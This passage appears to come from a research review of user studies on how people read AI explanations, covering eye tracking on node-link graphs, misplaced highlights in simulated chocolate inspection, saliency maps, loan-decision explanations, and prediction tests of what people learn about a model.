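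Researchers have also disagreed about whether crossings slow people down when they are not on the lines people need to follow. In 2002 Colin Ware, Purchase and colleagues reported that crossings on the shortest path slowed people down, but the total number in the drawing did not. The same year, Christof Körner and Dietrich Albert reported that the general disorder of a drawing with crossings slowed people down even when nothing crossed the lines they needed.

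Huang points to a difference between the tasks. Ware's team highlighted the end nodes, so people could concentrate on a few relevant links. Körner and Albert did not, so their readers had to keep checking where the nodes were and looked at more of the drawing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, also highlighted the end nodes and still found that the drawing as a whole mattered more.

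Yoghourdjian and colleagues gave 22 people with a computer science background 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes. They combined accuracy, time and self-rated difficulty into a single measure of how hard each graph was. The total number of crossings between links accounted for 69% of the variation in this measure, and the number of crossings on the shortest paths accounted for 47%. Bigger graphs have more crossings, and the number of nodes alone accounted for 70%. Nodes and total crossings together accounted for 81%, which suggests that crossings matter beyond their association with size.

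Yoghourdjian and colleagues attribute the disagreement to difficulty. Ware's graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93% of the answers were correct. Readers probably found the path quickly and met only the crossings along it. In a harder graph, they try many wrong routes and meet the crossings on those as well. In both cases, a crossing matters if the reader's search leads through it. But the evidence for this is indirect, because Yoghourdjian and colleagues did not design their graphs to separate the two kinds of crossing.

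### Changing the graph while people read it

Körner (2011), in *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes in comprehension*, divided the task of reading a graph into stages. The graphs were hierarchical, like a family tree or the folders on a computer, and a typical question was whether one item ranked above another. To answer, a person has to find the two items and then work out how the lines connect them. Körner gave people tasks that required only the search, only the reasoning, or both, and counted fixations in each phase. The properties of the graph mostly did not affect the search. Reasoning usually came last, as a separate stage, and crossing lines affected it.

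This agrees with Huang's observation that people looking for a node ignore the crossings. It also gives a way to divide the response time, since a delay that appears only after the reader has found both nodes is more likely to come from tracing and reasoning than from search. But the division depends on interpreting fixations. Late fixations between the two nodes could come from the reader working out the relation, checking an answer, or just resting their eyes there while pressing the button.

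In *Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in Graph Comprehension*, Körner, Höfler and colleagues (2014) therefore intervened. They tracked people's eyes and masked the graph once the search had finished. The mask should do little harm if people work out the relation while they search, but much more if they leave the reasoning until last. Comprehension was far worse than with unmasked graphs.

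The sudden mask may have made people forget an answer they already had. In a further experiment without a mask, the researchers secretly changed the relation between the two nodes after people had found them. Most responses matched the changed graph, so most people can't have been relying on a relation they had worked out earlier. They might have worked it out and then corrected themselves on a last look, but then they should have answered better when the mask appeared in the earlier experiment. Together, the two experiments support the conclusion better than either does alone.

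Such interventions justify a stronger inference than gaze recordings alone, which require the eye-mind assumption to get from a fixation to a mental process. Körner and colleagues changed what people could see at a chosen moment and observed what happened to their answers. They needed the tracker only to time the change, and the answers showed whether people still depended on the lines, regardless of what their fixations meant. The method requires a good rule for deciding when the search has ended, because intervening too early would interrupt it. It has also been tried on fairly simple questions, which may explain why the stages separated so cleanly.

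### One score for accuracy, effort and time

Two people can give the same answer in the same time even though one found the task easy and the other struggled. *Measuring effectiveness of graph visualizations* (Huang, Eades and Hong) makes this point and proposes a score that accounts for the difference in effort. The difference matters because a display that takes up less working memory leaves more for difficult thinking, as an earlier paper, *Predicting Graph Reading Performance* (Huang, Hong and Eades, 2006), explains. An overseer needs that capacity to judge the case.

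The score combines accuracy with response time and with people's own ratings of their mental effort, often on a scale from 1 to 9. These have different units, so each is first converted to a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations. The efficiency E is then

E = (z_accuracy − z_effort − z_time) / √3

Effort and time have minus signs because less of each is better. At E = 0, accuracy balances effort and time. Dividing by √3 makes E the geometric distance from that balance but does not change the drawings' ranking.

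The results below for three drawings are invented. Accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, effort averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and time averages 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

| Drawing | Accuracy | Effort | Time | z-scores (accuracy, effort, time) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 12 s | +1, +1, +1 | −0.58 |
| B | 80% | 3 | 10 s | 0, −1, 0 | +0.58 |
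| C | 70% | 4 | 8 s | −1, 0, −1 | 0 |

For drawing A, E = (1 − 1 − 1) / √3 = −0.58, the worst score, even though A has the most correct answers. The formula lets one standard deviation of speed offset one standard deviation of accuracy, regardless of how much each matters in practice. Here it treats 2 seconds as equal to 10 percentage points of accuracy, which a hospital would probably not accept if the errors were missed tumours. The z-scores also depend on which drawings are in the comparison, so an efficiency of 0.58 in one study can't be compared with 0.58 in another.

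In *An Aggregation-Based Overall Quality Measurement for Visualization*, Huang (2013) used the score with 35 students. A layout program improved each graph step by step, and Huang saved the drawing at four points, so the order of quality was known beforehand. From the worst drawings to the best, average time fell from 9.91 to 7.11 seconds and average effort from 3.60 to 3.09. Accuracy rose from 69% to 76%, but this increase was not significant. Efficiency rose from −0.74 to 0.48.

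The combined efficiency score distinguished three of the six pairs of conditions, time distinguished two, and accuracy distinguished none. But effort ratings alone distinguished the same three pairs. In a second test with 30 drawings of one graph, efficiency tracked a computed measure of layout quality only slightly more closely than effort did (standardised coefficients of 0.72 and −0.69). The combined score was therefore little better than asking people how hard the task was, and their answers are self-reports, which have the weaknesses that eye tracking is supposed to avoid.

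### When people give up

Another problem with response times is that people often fail to answer correctly when graphs are large. Yoghourdjian and colleagues let people answer "unsure", and more than half of the answers were wrong or unsure once graphs reached 100 nodes with two links per node, or 50 nodes with six. With six links per node, accuracy was about chance level from 75 nodes up.

Response time did not consistently track difficulty as these graphs grew. It rose moderately with the number of nodes in the sparsest graphs, with a correlation of 0.37, but the correlation in the densest graphs was −0.04. People apparently saw that the task was hopeless in the densest graphs and quickly chose "unsure". Excluding those answers raised the correlation to 0.31.

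The same happened with pupil size, which an eye tracker also records and which tends to increase with mental effort. Pupils widened as the graphs became harder and then narrowed again for the hardest, even though this analysis left out the unsure answers. Most measures of brain activity followed the same curve. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people had stopped trying without admitting it. Pupil size therefore doesn't show whether someone answered quickly because the task was easy or because they gave up, and researchers still have to check whether the answer was right.

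People also differ in how soon they reach that point. Liu (2015), in *The Evaluation of Information Visualization Techniques Using Eye Tracking*, tested 43 people and found that their spatial reasoning ability significantly affected how well they read graphs. Someone who reads an attribution graph slowly may be weak at tracing lines in general, which is another reason to test each person on every display being compared.

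### What to expect from attribution graphs

Reading an attribution graph involves tracing paths, so some of these findings should carry over. Crossings at small angles should slow people who follow influence from an input word to the output, but hardly affect those who only look for a node with a particular label. Many readers will probably be unable to trace paths in graphs with more than about 50 to 100 visible nodes if the links are dense and the software offers no help. Yoghourdjian and colleagues did not let people interact with their graphs. Software that highlights a selected node's links would probably raise the limit considerably, because readers would no longer have to pick out each line by eye.

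The pull towards the target could cause a more serious mistake. In the earlier example, an arrow ran from "Kyoto" to "Japan" and another from "Japan" to "yen". Suppose the graph also had a weak arrow straight from "Kyoto" to "yen", and the layout placed "Japan" far off to one side. If the geodesic-path tendency holds, many people would follow the direct arrow first. Those who stopped there would conclude that the model had simply memorised a link between the city and the currency, when most of the influence went through the country. An experimenter could test this by moving the "Japan" node without changing any arrow or weight, and asking participants which route was stronger.

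That question differs from those in the experiments above, where the shortest path was always the right answer. In an attribution graph, a path with three strong links can matter more than one with a single weak link, so readers have to compare line widths as well as count steps. The results on crossings probably apply to tracing paths, but they don't show how well people judge line widths.

Meaningful labels create a further difficulty. Most people know that Japan's currency is the yen, so they could quickly and correctly say that "Japan" leads to "yen" without following any arrow, whereas they couldn't guess how node 13 relates to node 6. Körner's method offers a way to detect this. Once a reader has found both nodes, the software could remove the arrow between them. A reader who still reports a connection has answered from general knowledge, or at least has not looked at where the arrow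 was since it disappeared.

Designers can also make an attribution graph much easier to read by pruning more links. People will find paths faster and more accurately, and report less effort. But the pruned graph contains less information about the model, so these improvements don't show that the same information has become easier to understand. If the removed links substantially influenced the output, the graph is also a less faithful picture of the model.

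## Eye-tracking experiments on highlighted images

The graphs in these experiments were always accurate, so anyone who traced the lines correctly got the right answer. A highlight on an image can be in the wrong place, so the viewer has to decide how far to rely on it. About thirty years of research on visual cues, such as boxes around suspicious luggage, has found that cues help people spot the targets they mark but often make people miss targets elsewhere in the image, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Most of these studies recorded only answers and response times. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) also used an eye tracker to find out how people search when a highlight is wrong.

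### Inspecting chocolate with a simulated AI

Thirty people from a university participant pool played quality inspectors in a chocolate factory. They looked at photographs of a mould with 81 bars in three rows. In two thirds of the trials one bar had a small fault, such as a crack, a hair or an air bubble. Before each photograph, they saw the AI's classification of the chocolate as faulty or okay for 1.5 seconds. They then had five seconds to press a key for "faulty" or "okay".

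Each participant did one block of 90 trials with only the AI's verdict and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes instead of using a real AI, so that each combination of right and wrong came up a fixed number of times.

| Combination | Verdict | Actual state of the chocolate | Red box | Trials per block |
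|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 42 |
| Misplaced highlight | Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 |
| Miss | Okay | Faulty | None | 9 |
| Correct rejection | Okay | Intact | None | 21 |
| False alarm | Faulty | Intact | On an intact bar | 9 |

When the highlight is misplaced, the AI is right that the chocolate is faulty but the box is on the wrong bar, which simulates an unfaithful explanation. The matching trials in the block without boxes had the same correct verdict and the same kind of fault, so any difference between the blocks comes from the box.

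### The cost behind the average benefit

On average, the highlights cut response times from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds and error rates from 14.3% to 8.7%. But almost half of the trials were correct detections, where the error rate fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. With misplaced highlights, it rose from 17.2% to 27.4%. When Müller and colleagues gave the five combinations equal weight, the error rates with and without highlights were almost the same (13.5% and 13.9%). The average benefit therefore depends on how often the highlights are in the right place, and a factory with a worse explanation method would benefit less.

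The faults in this experiment varied a lot in difficulty, with people getting 4% of the air bubble trials wrong and 45% of the crack trials. For a second experiment with 30 new participants, the researchers used only cracks, copied one bar into all 81 positions to make the lighting uniform, and increased each block to 150 trials. The table gives the results with and without highlights.

| Combination | Errors | Response time | Trials in which people looked at the fault |
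|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% → 1.9% | 3.2 s → 1.2 s | 73.5% → 93.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 29.3% → 54.1% | 3.1 s → 2.9 s | 74.9% → 53.6% |
| Miss | 43.1% → 50.9% | 3.2 s → 3.0 s | 68.9% → 68.4% |
| Correct rejection | 2.8% → 2.2% | 3.7 s → 3.5 s | no fault |
| False alarm | 9.5% → 6.7% | 4.1 s → 3.1 s | no fault |

On average, people again made fewer errors with highlights (12.5%) than without them (24.3%). But people shown a misplaced highlight now got more than half of the trials wrong. Their response times did not differ significantly from those of people without highlights, so response times alone would not have revealed the problem.

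### Fast answers from people who stopped checking

The eye movements explain why the times stayed the same. With a misplaced highlight, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without highlights (0.7 and 1.2 seconds in the first experiment). They spent much of the saved time looking at the intact bar in the red box. As a result, they looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. In the first experiment, the drop was smaller, from 85.8% to 75.5%.

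People took the same shortcut on false alarms. They checked the highlighted bar, saw that it was intact and answered "okay" a second sooner than without highlights, after searching the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9. They made no more errors, because these moulds had no fault to miss, but the same habit led them to pass faulty chocolate when the highlight was misplaced. The gaze data show that people had cut their search short. Speed and accuracy alone would suggest that the highlights made these moulds easier to inspect, because someone who stops checking early can still be right.

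Correct rejections give another reason to be careful with response times. These trials looked identical in both blocks, since a verdict of "okay" never came with a box, but people still answered about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster in the block with highlights. The faster answers therefore can't mean that the display was easier to understand. Müller and colleagues suggest that people found it reassuring when a system that could mark faults marked none. A study that compares two displays in separate blocks could mistake such a change in attitude for easier reading.

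### Not looking and misjudging

An inspector who passes a faulty mould may never have looked at the fault, or may have looked at it and not recognised it. The inspector's answer and response time can be the same in both cases. Software that points out unsearched areas could help in the first case, but an inspector who doesn't recognise the fault needs training or a clearer image.

The figures from the second experiment allow a rough division between errors where people did not look at the fault and errors where they looked but misjudged it. With misplaced highlights, people made errors in 54.1% of trials and did not look at the fault in 46.4%. Even if they made an error every time they did not look, they must have looked at the fault and still passed the mould in at least 7.7% of trials. For misses in the block with highlights, the same subtraction gives at least 19.3% (50.9 minus 31.6).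 Not looking could therefore account for most of the errors with misplaced highlights, while misjudgement must account for over a third of the errors on misses. The change between the blocks is consistent with this, as misplaced highlights raised the error rate by 24.8 percentage points and lowered the share of trials in which people looked at the fault by 21.3 points.

The division is approximate. The area of interest around each fault was 100 pixels wide, about five times the fault's width, to allow for tracking error, so some fixations in it may have been on a neighbouring bar. A fixation in the right place also doesn't prove that the person noticed anything there, as with the gorilla in the lung scans.

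Gaze data can also show when people gave a correct answer without good reason. When the highlight was misplaced, anyone who simply believed the AI's verdict and pressed "faulty" would have been right every time. For these trials, Müller and colleagues therefore counted a "faulty" answer as justified only if the person had looked at the fault, and an "okay" answer only if the person had searched beyond the highlighted box. Nobody appeared to trust the AI blindly. Unjustified answers were rare in both experiments, though more common in the second, where the task was harder.

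The averages hide large differences between participants. In both experiments, a few people hardly searched the rest of the mould after checking the box, a few searched it at length, and the others fell in between. In the second experiment, error rates with misplaced highlights spanned almost the whole possible range, and participants who often answered "okay" tended to be quick. Because participants didn't divide clearly into those who checked and those who didn't, it would be hard to set a minimum search time below which an overseer counts as careless. An "okay" answer counted as justified after just one fixation outside the box, so that label is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone searched.

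### What people took the highlight to mean

The inspectors could read the display, since a red box is hard to misunderstand, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many seem to have reasoned that if the marked bar was intact, the AI must have been wrong about the whole mould. Müller and colleagues compare this with an AI that classifies a photograph as a dog and highlights the grass. People would suspect a problem with the AI or the explanation, and few would conclude that the animal is not a dog.

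The inspectors may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, in which case they misunderstood the system. Or they may have known this but not thought it worth searching 80 more bars within five seconds. The eye movements would look the same in both cases. The researchers could have distinguished the two by asking the inspectors beforehand what an empty box implies, or by repeating the task without a deadline. In either case, the inspectors rejected a correct verdict because of a bad explanation, which is the opposite of overreliance.

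The effect of misplaced highlights also depends on the comparison. When highlights were shown, people made errors about as often when the box was in the wrong place (54.1%) as when the AI missed the fault altogether (50.9%). Misplaced highlights greatly increased errors compared with showing the verdict alone, because people did fairly well when they knew only that the AI considered the mould faulty. If a classifier is usually right but its explanation method often isn't, it may be better to show only the verdict.

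The results may not carry over directly to professional overseers. The participants were not trained inspectors, two thirds of the moulds were faulty, and the highlights were neat boxes, not blurred heatmaps. Any irregularity in the chocolate was a fault, so people had little left to judge once they had found it. Where highlights did harm, they therefore mainly harmed the search. Radiologists also have to tell tumours from harmless shadows, so highlights on medical images may distort their judgement of what they have found as well. Earlier studies with such ambiguous images often found that false alarms did the most damage.

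A later chocolate study, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, examined that kind of judgement. Highlights made people discard more chocolate when the faults were large but inconspicuous, and less when the faults were smaller but more conspicuous. This happened only when people relied entirely on the highlighted image and did not inspect the original. An eye tracker can establish fairly reliably whether an overseer looks at the original, if the two images are far enough apart on the screen.

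Mixed results like these are common. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were less common in tasks about the image, such as finding a fault, than in tasks about the AI.

### Saliency maps in textile production

In the chocolate experiments, the researchers knew where people ought to look. Gaze is harder to interpret when the relevant evidence isn't confined to one spot. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gaze of ten people who had to act on a model's output in a 20-decision maintenance task from textile fibre production. One group saw the model's output and input data, and the other also saw a saliency map.

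Azadi and colleagues found that people with the map looked less at the input data and trusted the model more than people without it. Their level of trust was closer to an expert's, and they made slightly better decisions, but the researchers worry that they trusted the model too much.

The shorter time on the input data has at least two explanations. The map may have helped people find the relevant data faster, or it may have replaced their own examination of the data, as the red boxes did in the chocolate task. The closer match with the expert seems to favour the first explanation, but if the expert accepted most of the model's outputs, people who accepted nearly everything without understanding the map would also match the expert closely. It would be much better evidence that people had used the map well if they rejected the same outputs as the expert after looking at the relevant data.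 With only ten people split between two groups, even the basic differences could be due to who happened to be in each group. For the same reason, the lack of a significant slowdown is only weak evidence that the map doesn't slow people down.

### Redesigned explanations of loan decisions

People may also look less at a display they misunderstand. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, tested four ways of explaining why a model had approved or rejected a bank loan. The study combined gaze data with interviews, so it could compare what people looked at with what they believed, although its displays were not highlights on images.

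Two of the displays, LIME and SHAP, were bar charts showing how much each entry in the application influenced the decision. DICE listed changes to the application that would have reversed the decision. Anchors gave a short list of conditions that were enough for the decision, such as a certain account balance together with a certain loan purpose. Meza Martínez first redesigned all four over three rounds, with feedback from users, to make them easier to compare. Meza Martínez then had to increase the spacing in some displays and cut the bar charts from seven entries to six so that the eye tracker could detect which line a person was looking at.

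The laboratory study analysed the eye movements of 19 people, nearly all of them students, who each used all four displays. They spent the least time on Anchors explanations of approved loans. These contained two conditions on average, whereas DICE explanations of approved loans contained almost twelve changes, so the difference in time mostly reflects how much there was to read.

In interviews with all 22 participants, 59% described the Anchors explanations as simple and easy to understand. But six people found them very strict or specific, and complained that the system took nothing else into account. Two thought applicants could easily exploit loopholes, and one decided that a system with such simple rules could not be AI. The model did use the other entries, but an Anchors rule lists only conditions that are usually enough to settle the decision for similar applications. The people who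 saw loopholes were partly right, because the rule does imply that changing other entries would usually make no difference for those applications. But they mistook a rule about one region of the model's behaviour for a description of the whole model.

The misunderstandings of Anchors came out only because someone asked participants about it. Under the usual interpretation of gaze, its short looking times and ratings of "easy" would have made it seem the best understood of the four. However, in the second round of redesign, people who saw an earlier version of Anchors did better in a forward prediction test than people who saw SHAP. *Does this Explanation Help?* (Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues, 2023), the journal article on the study, concludes that people do not necessarily prefer simple explanations.

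Participants directed a smaller share of their fixations at the DICE explanation than at either bar chart, and a larger share at the table with the applicant's details. Meza Martínez infers that they kept going back to the table to make sense of the proposed changes, which could require a lot of mental effort. Yet eight of the 22 participants called DICE straightforward or easy to follow. Looking something up in a table takes time and eye movements, but it isn't necessarily difficult.

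Gaze was most useful for the more modest purpose of deciding what to display. DICE offered three alternative sets of changes, and people looked at the third much less than at the other two. A designer could drop the third set to save space without having to interpret what a fixation means.

### Scoring saliency maps by where people look

Other researchers track people's gaze on plain images, before they have seen any explanation. They combine the fixations into a heatmap and score a saliency map by how closely it matches. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), built such a benchmark from 62 people who explained in writing why each of 160 photographs deserved its label, such as "zebra" or "pizza". Because eye tracking is slow and expensive, they also trained a model to predict where people would look, which let them score saliency maps for images that nobody had viewed in the laboratory.

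The target depends on what the viewers are doing. In a pilot study with 20 people, Yang and colleagues found that fixations concentrated on fewer features when people had to explain a label than when they just looked at the picture. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, found that people explored the image more widely when explaining than when classifying. The same saliency map could therefore get three different scores, depending on whether the viewers were looking freely, classifying or explaining. The target also depends on which viewers are included. Yang and colleagues used only the fixations of people who explored widely, because computer vision specialists tended to rate those people's written explanations more highly.

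The score also depends on the formula. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon similarity. The researcher first scales the saliency map P and the gaze map Q so that each sums to 1, and averages them into a third map, M = (P + Q) / 2. The similarity is then

JSS = 1 − ½ [Σ P log₂(P/M) + Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

where the sums run over all the pixels. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap at all. Another measure, the Pearson correlation, asks whether the pixels that are above average in one map also tend to be above average in the other.

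These two measures can give very different results. Suppose the four quarters of an image receive 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of people's gaze, while the saliency map gives them 25%, 35%, 25% and 15%. The Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but the correlation is exactly 0. Both maps are spread over the whole image, so they overlap a lot even though the saliency map's brightest quarter is not the one where people looked most.

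Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, found such disagreements with real models. They trained an image classifier on chest X-rays in two ways, adjusting the whole network or keeping most of it frozen. The frozen version's saliency maps were closer to human gaze by Jensen–Shannon similarity (0.65 against 0.48), but it classified fewer X-rays correctly (73.8% against 81.3%). By correlation, the fully adjusted version's maps were closer to human gaze (0.16 against −0.04). A model of a different type had the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity (0.82) and the lowest accuracy (63.6%). Stefani and colleagues stress that they do not regard a model as better simply because it resembles people.

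### Why a match shows only plausibility

A saliency map is plausible if it marks what people would expect to matter. A match with human gaze is reasonable evidence of plausibility, although viewers also tend to look at the centre of a picture and at eye-catching details unrelated to the task.

A map's agreement with radiologists' gaze is not evidence that the map is faithful to the model. Radiologists look mostly at the lung, so for the X-ray model that relied on a text marker, the faulty map that coloured the lung red would match their gaze well. An accurate map would highlight the marker and score poorly, although it is the map that would alert an overseer to the problem.

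A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that it could mean the model relies on unsuitable parts of the image, the explanation method misrepresents the model, or people are wrong about what matters. A model may also use different evidence that works equally well. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that used the surface and lines of the court to answer a question about a sports picture correctly, whereas people looked at the players.

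*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues the opposite, that saliency maps are ultimately meant for people, so agreement with human gaze should take precedence over other criteria. This is a good reason to want maps people can understand. For an overseer, however, a map that looks right while the model relies on the wrong thing is worse than one that looks odd, because the odd map gives the overseer a reason to investigate.

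Researchers can test a map's faithfulness without any viewers. In a deletion test, they remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the model loses confidence in its answer. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) ran this test on 200 images of hand signs. The area under the confidence curve, roughly the average confidence during the deletion, was 0.081 when pixels were removed in the map's order and 0.211 when they were removed in random order. Restoring pixels in the map's order also brought confidence back sooner than restoring them at random (0.888 against 0.605). The map had therefore found pixels that the model relied on, though doing better than a random order is a fairly weak test.

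Heatmaps of human gaze are sometimes faithful to what a model relies on. Müller, Thoß and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps of human eye movements identified what a neural network relied on better than four explanation methods did. Establishing this required a test on the network, because it could not be inferred from the similarity between the heatmaps. The result could be different for another model.

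A match between a saliency map and human gaze also doesn't show that anyone understood the map, because the people who supplied the gaze data never saw it. They saw only the original image, such as a photograph of a zebra or a chest X-ray. Their eye movements can't show whether an overseer would know which output the map refers to, or would mistake a faint influence for a strong one because the colour scale had been stretched. A map may match a radiologist's gaze perfectly and still leave the radiologist unable to predict what the model would do with the next patient.

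## Experiments that test directly what people learn about a model

The simplest way to test whether people can predict a model's outputs is to ask them to predict some. Researchers who want to use gaze or response times as evidence of understanding need to check those measures against such a test. For example, if people who look back and forth between a heatmap and a scan also predict the model better, those eye movements are more likely to reflect checking than confusion.

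Ratings are easier to collect than direct tests of understanding. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether saliency maps gave them enough information to understand a model's decision. But a student could give a map the top rating even after drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

In forward prediction tests, which most papers call forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes these from counterfactual simulation, in which people have already seen the output and its explanation and predict what the model will do when the input changes. For the X-ray model that relied on a text marker, a forward question would be whether it will report a nodule on a new scan, and a counterfactual question would be whether its verdict will change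 if someone covers the marker. Counterfactual questions especially suit saliency maps, which are supposed to mark the parts of the input that matter.

Overseers also need to know when a model is wrong, so some researchers instead ask people to predict whether its answer is correct. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested this with a model that answered questions about pictures. People who saw maps of where the model had focused made the right prediction 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for people without maps. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map marked a relevant part of the picture, but a model can focus on the right part and still answer wrongly.

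### Saliency maps for an object detector

Qi, Zhang and colleagues combined prediction tests with eye tracking in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (2024), so their experiment bears most directly on whether gaze reveals understanding. The AI they used, Yolo-v5s, draws boxes around objects in traffic photographs. It can detect a vehicle (a hit), overlook one (a miss) or report one that isn't there (a false alarm).

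Sixty-eight people aged 18 to 30 first marked the vehicles themselves. They then took two prediction tests, completed a training phase and retook the tests with new images. Each of the three image sets contained 32 photographs. In the forward test, boxes marked all the real targets, and people clicked on those they thought the AI would detect and on anything else they thought it would mistake for a target. In the counterfactual test, they saw a target the AI had detected, then the same photograph with a block of random colours covering a twentieth of the target's box. They judged whether the AI's output would change. During training, everyone saw the AI's hits, misses and false alarms in different colours. One randomly chosen group could also switch to a saliency map.

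After training, people identified a larger share of the AI's false alarms (p < 0.001) and did better on the counterfactual test (p = 0.009). They did not get better at telling hits from misses, which Qi and colleagues measured as

d′ = z(share of hits clicked) − z(share of misses clicked)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who clicks on 80% of the vehicles that the AI detects and 50% of those it misses scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. Someone who clicks on 80% of both scores 0, because expecting the AI to detect most things requires no knowledge of where it fails.

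The saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results. People who had seen only the coloured boxes learned roughly as much, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Earlier experiments with image classifiers had been more favourable to saliency maps. In 2020, for example, Alqaraawi and colleagues reported that the maps helped people predict a classifier's output on new images.

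Qi and colleagues turned people's fixations into heatmaps and ran a deletion test on them, removing the most-viewed parts of the image first. These heatmaps were about as faithful to the AI as the saliency maps. This suggests that the saliency maps added so little here because people already looked at the parts of the image that the AI relied on.

### Whether gaze predicted what people had learned

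To describe where people looked and in what order, Qi and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models. Such a model summarises a person's eye movements on an image as a few regions and the probabilities of moving between them. Two styles emerged from the first task. Explorative viewers scanned a wide area around the centre, and focused viewers mostly followed the horizon, where vehicles are most likely to be. A person's position between the two styles is

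(L_E − L_F) / (|L_E| + |L_F|)

where L_E and L_F are the log-likelihoods of the person's eye movements under the explorative and the focused model. This measure did not change after training (p = 0.92), even though people had become better at predicting false alarms. Judged by their viewing style, they had learned nothing.

Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the eye movements were, did rise after training (p = 0.003), again regardless of the maps. People whose entropy rose more also improved more at identifying false alarms (p = 0.035), but this relationship explained only 7% of the variation in improvement. Knowing how much a person's entropy had changed would therefore reduce the typical error in estimating their improvement by less than 4%. The paper reports five relationships between changes in entropy and changes in people's predictions, and none would remain significant after the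 standard correction for five tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01.

People whose entropy rose more also ended up with less accurate beliefs about the AI's precision, the share of its detections that are correct (p = 0.011). Greater suspicion of the AI could explain both relationships. The false-alarm score is the share of false alarms that a person identifies, with no deduction for wrong guesses, so people who suspect more objects will score higher. People did guess more false alarms after training. Anyone who clicks on objects all over a photograph also has to look all over it, which could raise entropy, and would expect the AI to make more false alarms than it does. The rise in entropy would then reflect suspicion more than understanding. A score that penalised wrong guesses would help to separate the two.

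### Correct predictions from people who can't state the rule

Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort irregular curves into two classes. The class depended on a single feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred by chance along the rest of the curve, so people needed a heatmap to know which one determined the class. The heatmap marked the feature's location but didn't show which class was correct.

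In one group, the heatmap was centred on the right stretch of the curve. In the other three, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped with that stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who named the rule | People who described only the heatmap |
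|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 1 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 7 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 9 |

Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near chance, while 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. These 11 people may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing. They may also have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is plausible because the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. Other people named the rule but predicted poorly, including 9 of the 17 who named it in the 85% group. A gaze measure could therefore agree with how well people predict but disagree with whether they can name the rule, or the reverse.

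*CoAX* (2026) describes one way to investigate such cases, by building a cognitive model of the reasoning strategies people use in forward prediction. If two strategies lead to different predictions on certain inputs, a person's pattern of mistakes can help show which one they used.

Self-ratings measured understanding less well than either test. In the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. Ratings were weakly to moderately related to accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but mostly unrelated to it when they were not. Researchers who validated gaze against self-ratings could end up measuring confidence rather than understanding.

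Baer and colleagues did not track eye movements, but their heatmaps had the same colours and smoothness in all four groups, so a shifted heatmap would probably have attracted as many fixations as a correct one. People nevertheless learned much less from the shifted one.

### Misreading highlighted words

People in the curve experiment could fail because they misread the heatmap or because they couldn't work out the rule. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested only how people read a heatmap. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with stronger colours on the words that had supposedly mattered more to a model judging whether the review was positive. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Schuff and colleagues had assigned the colours at random,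 so colour was the only real information about importance.

The ratings depended on the colours, but also on several other factors. Workers gave lower ratings to short words, and higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong positive or negative meanings. Capitalisation, the position of the word and how many sentences the worker had already rated also affected the ratings. The effect of word length appeared again in a German fact-checking task and with scores from a real explanation method.

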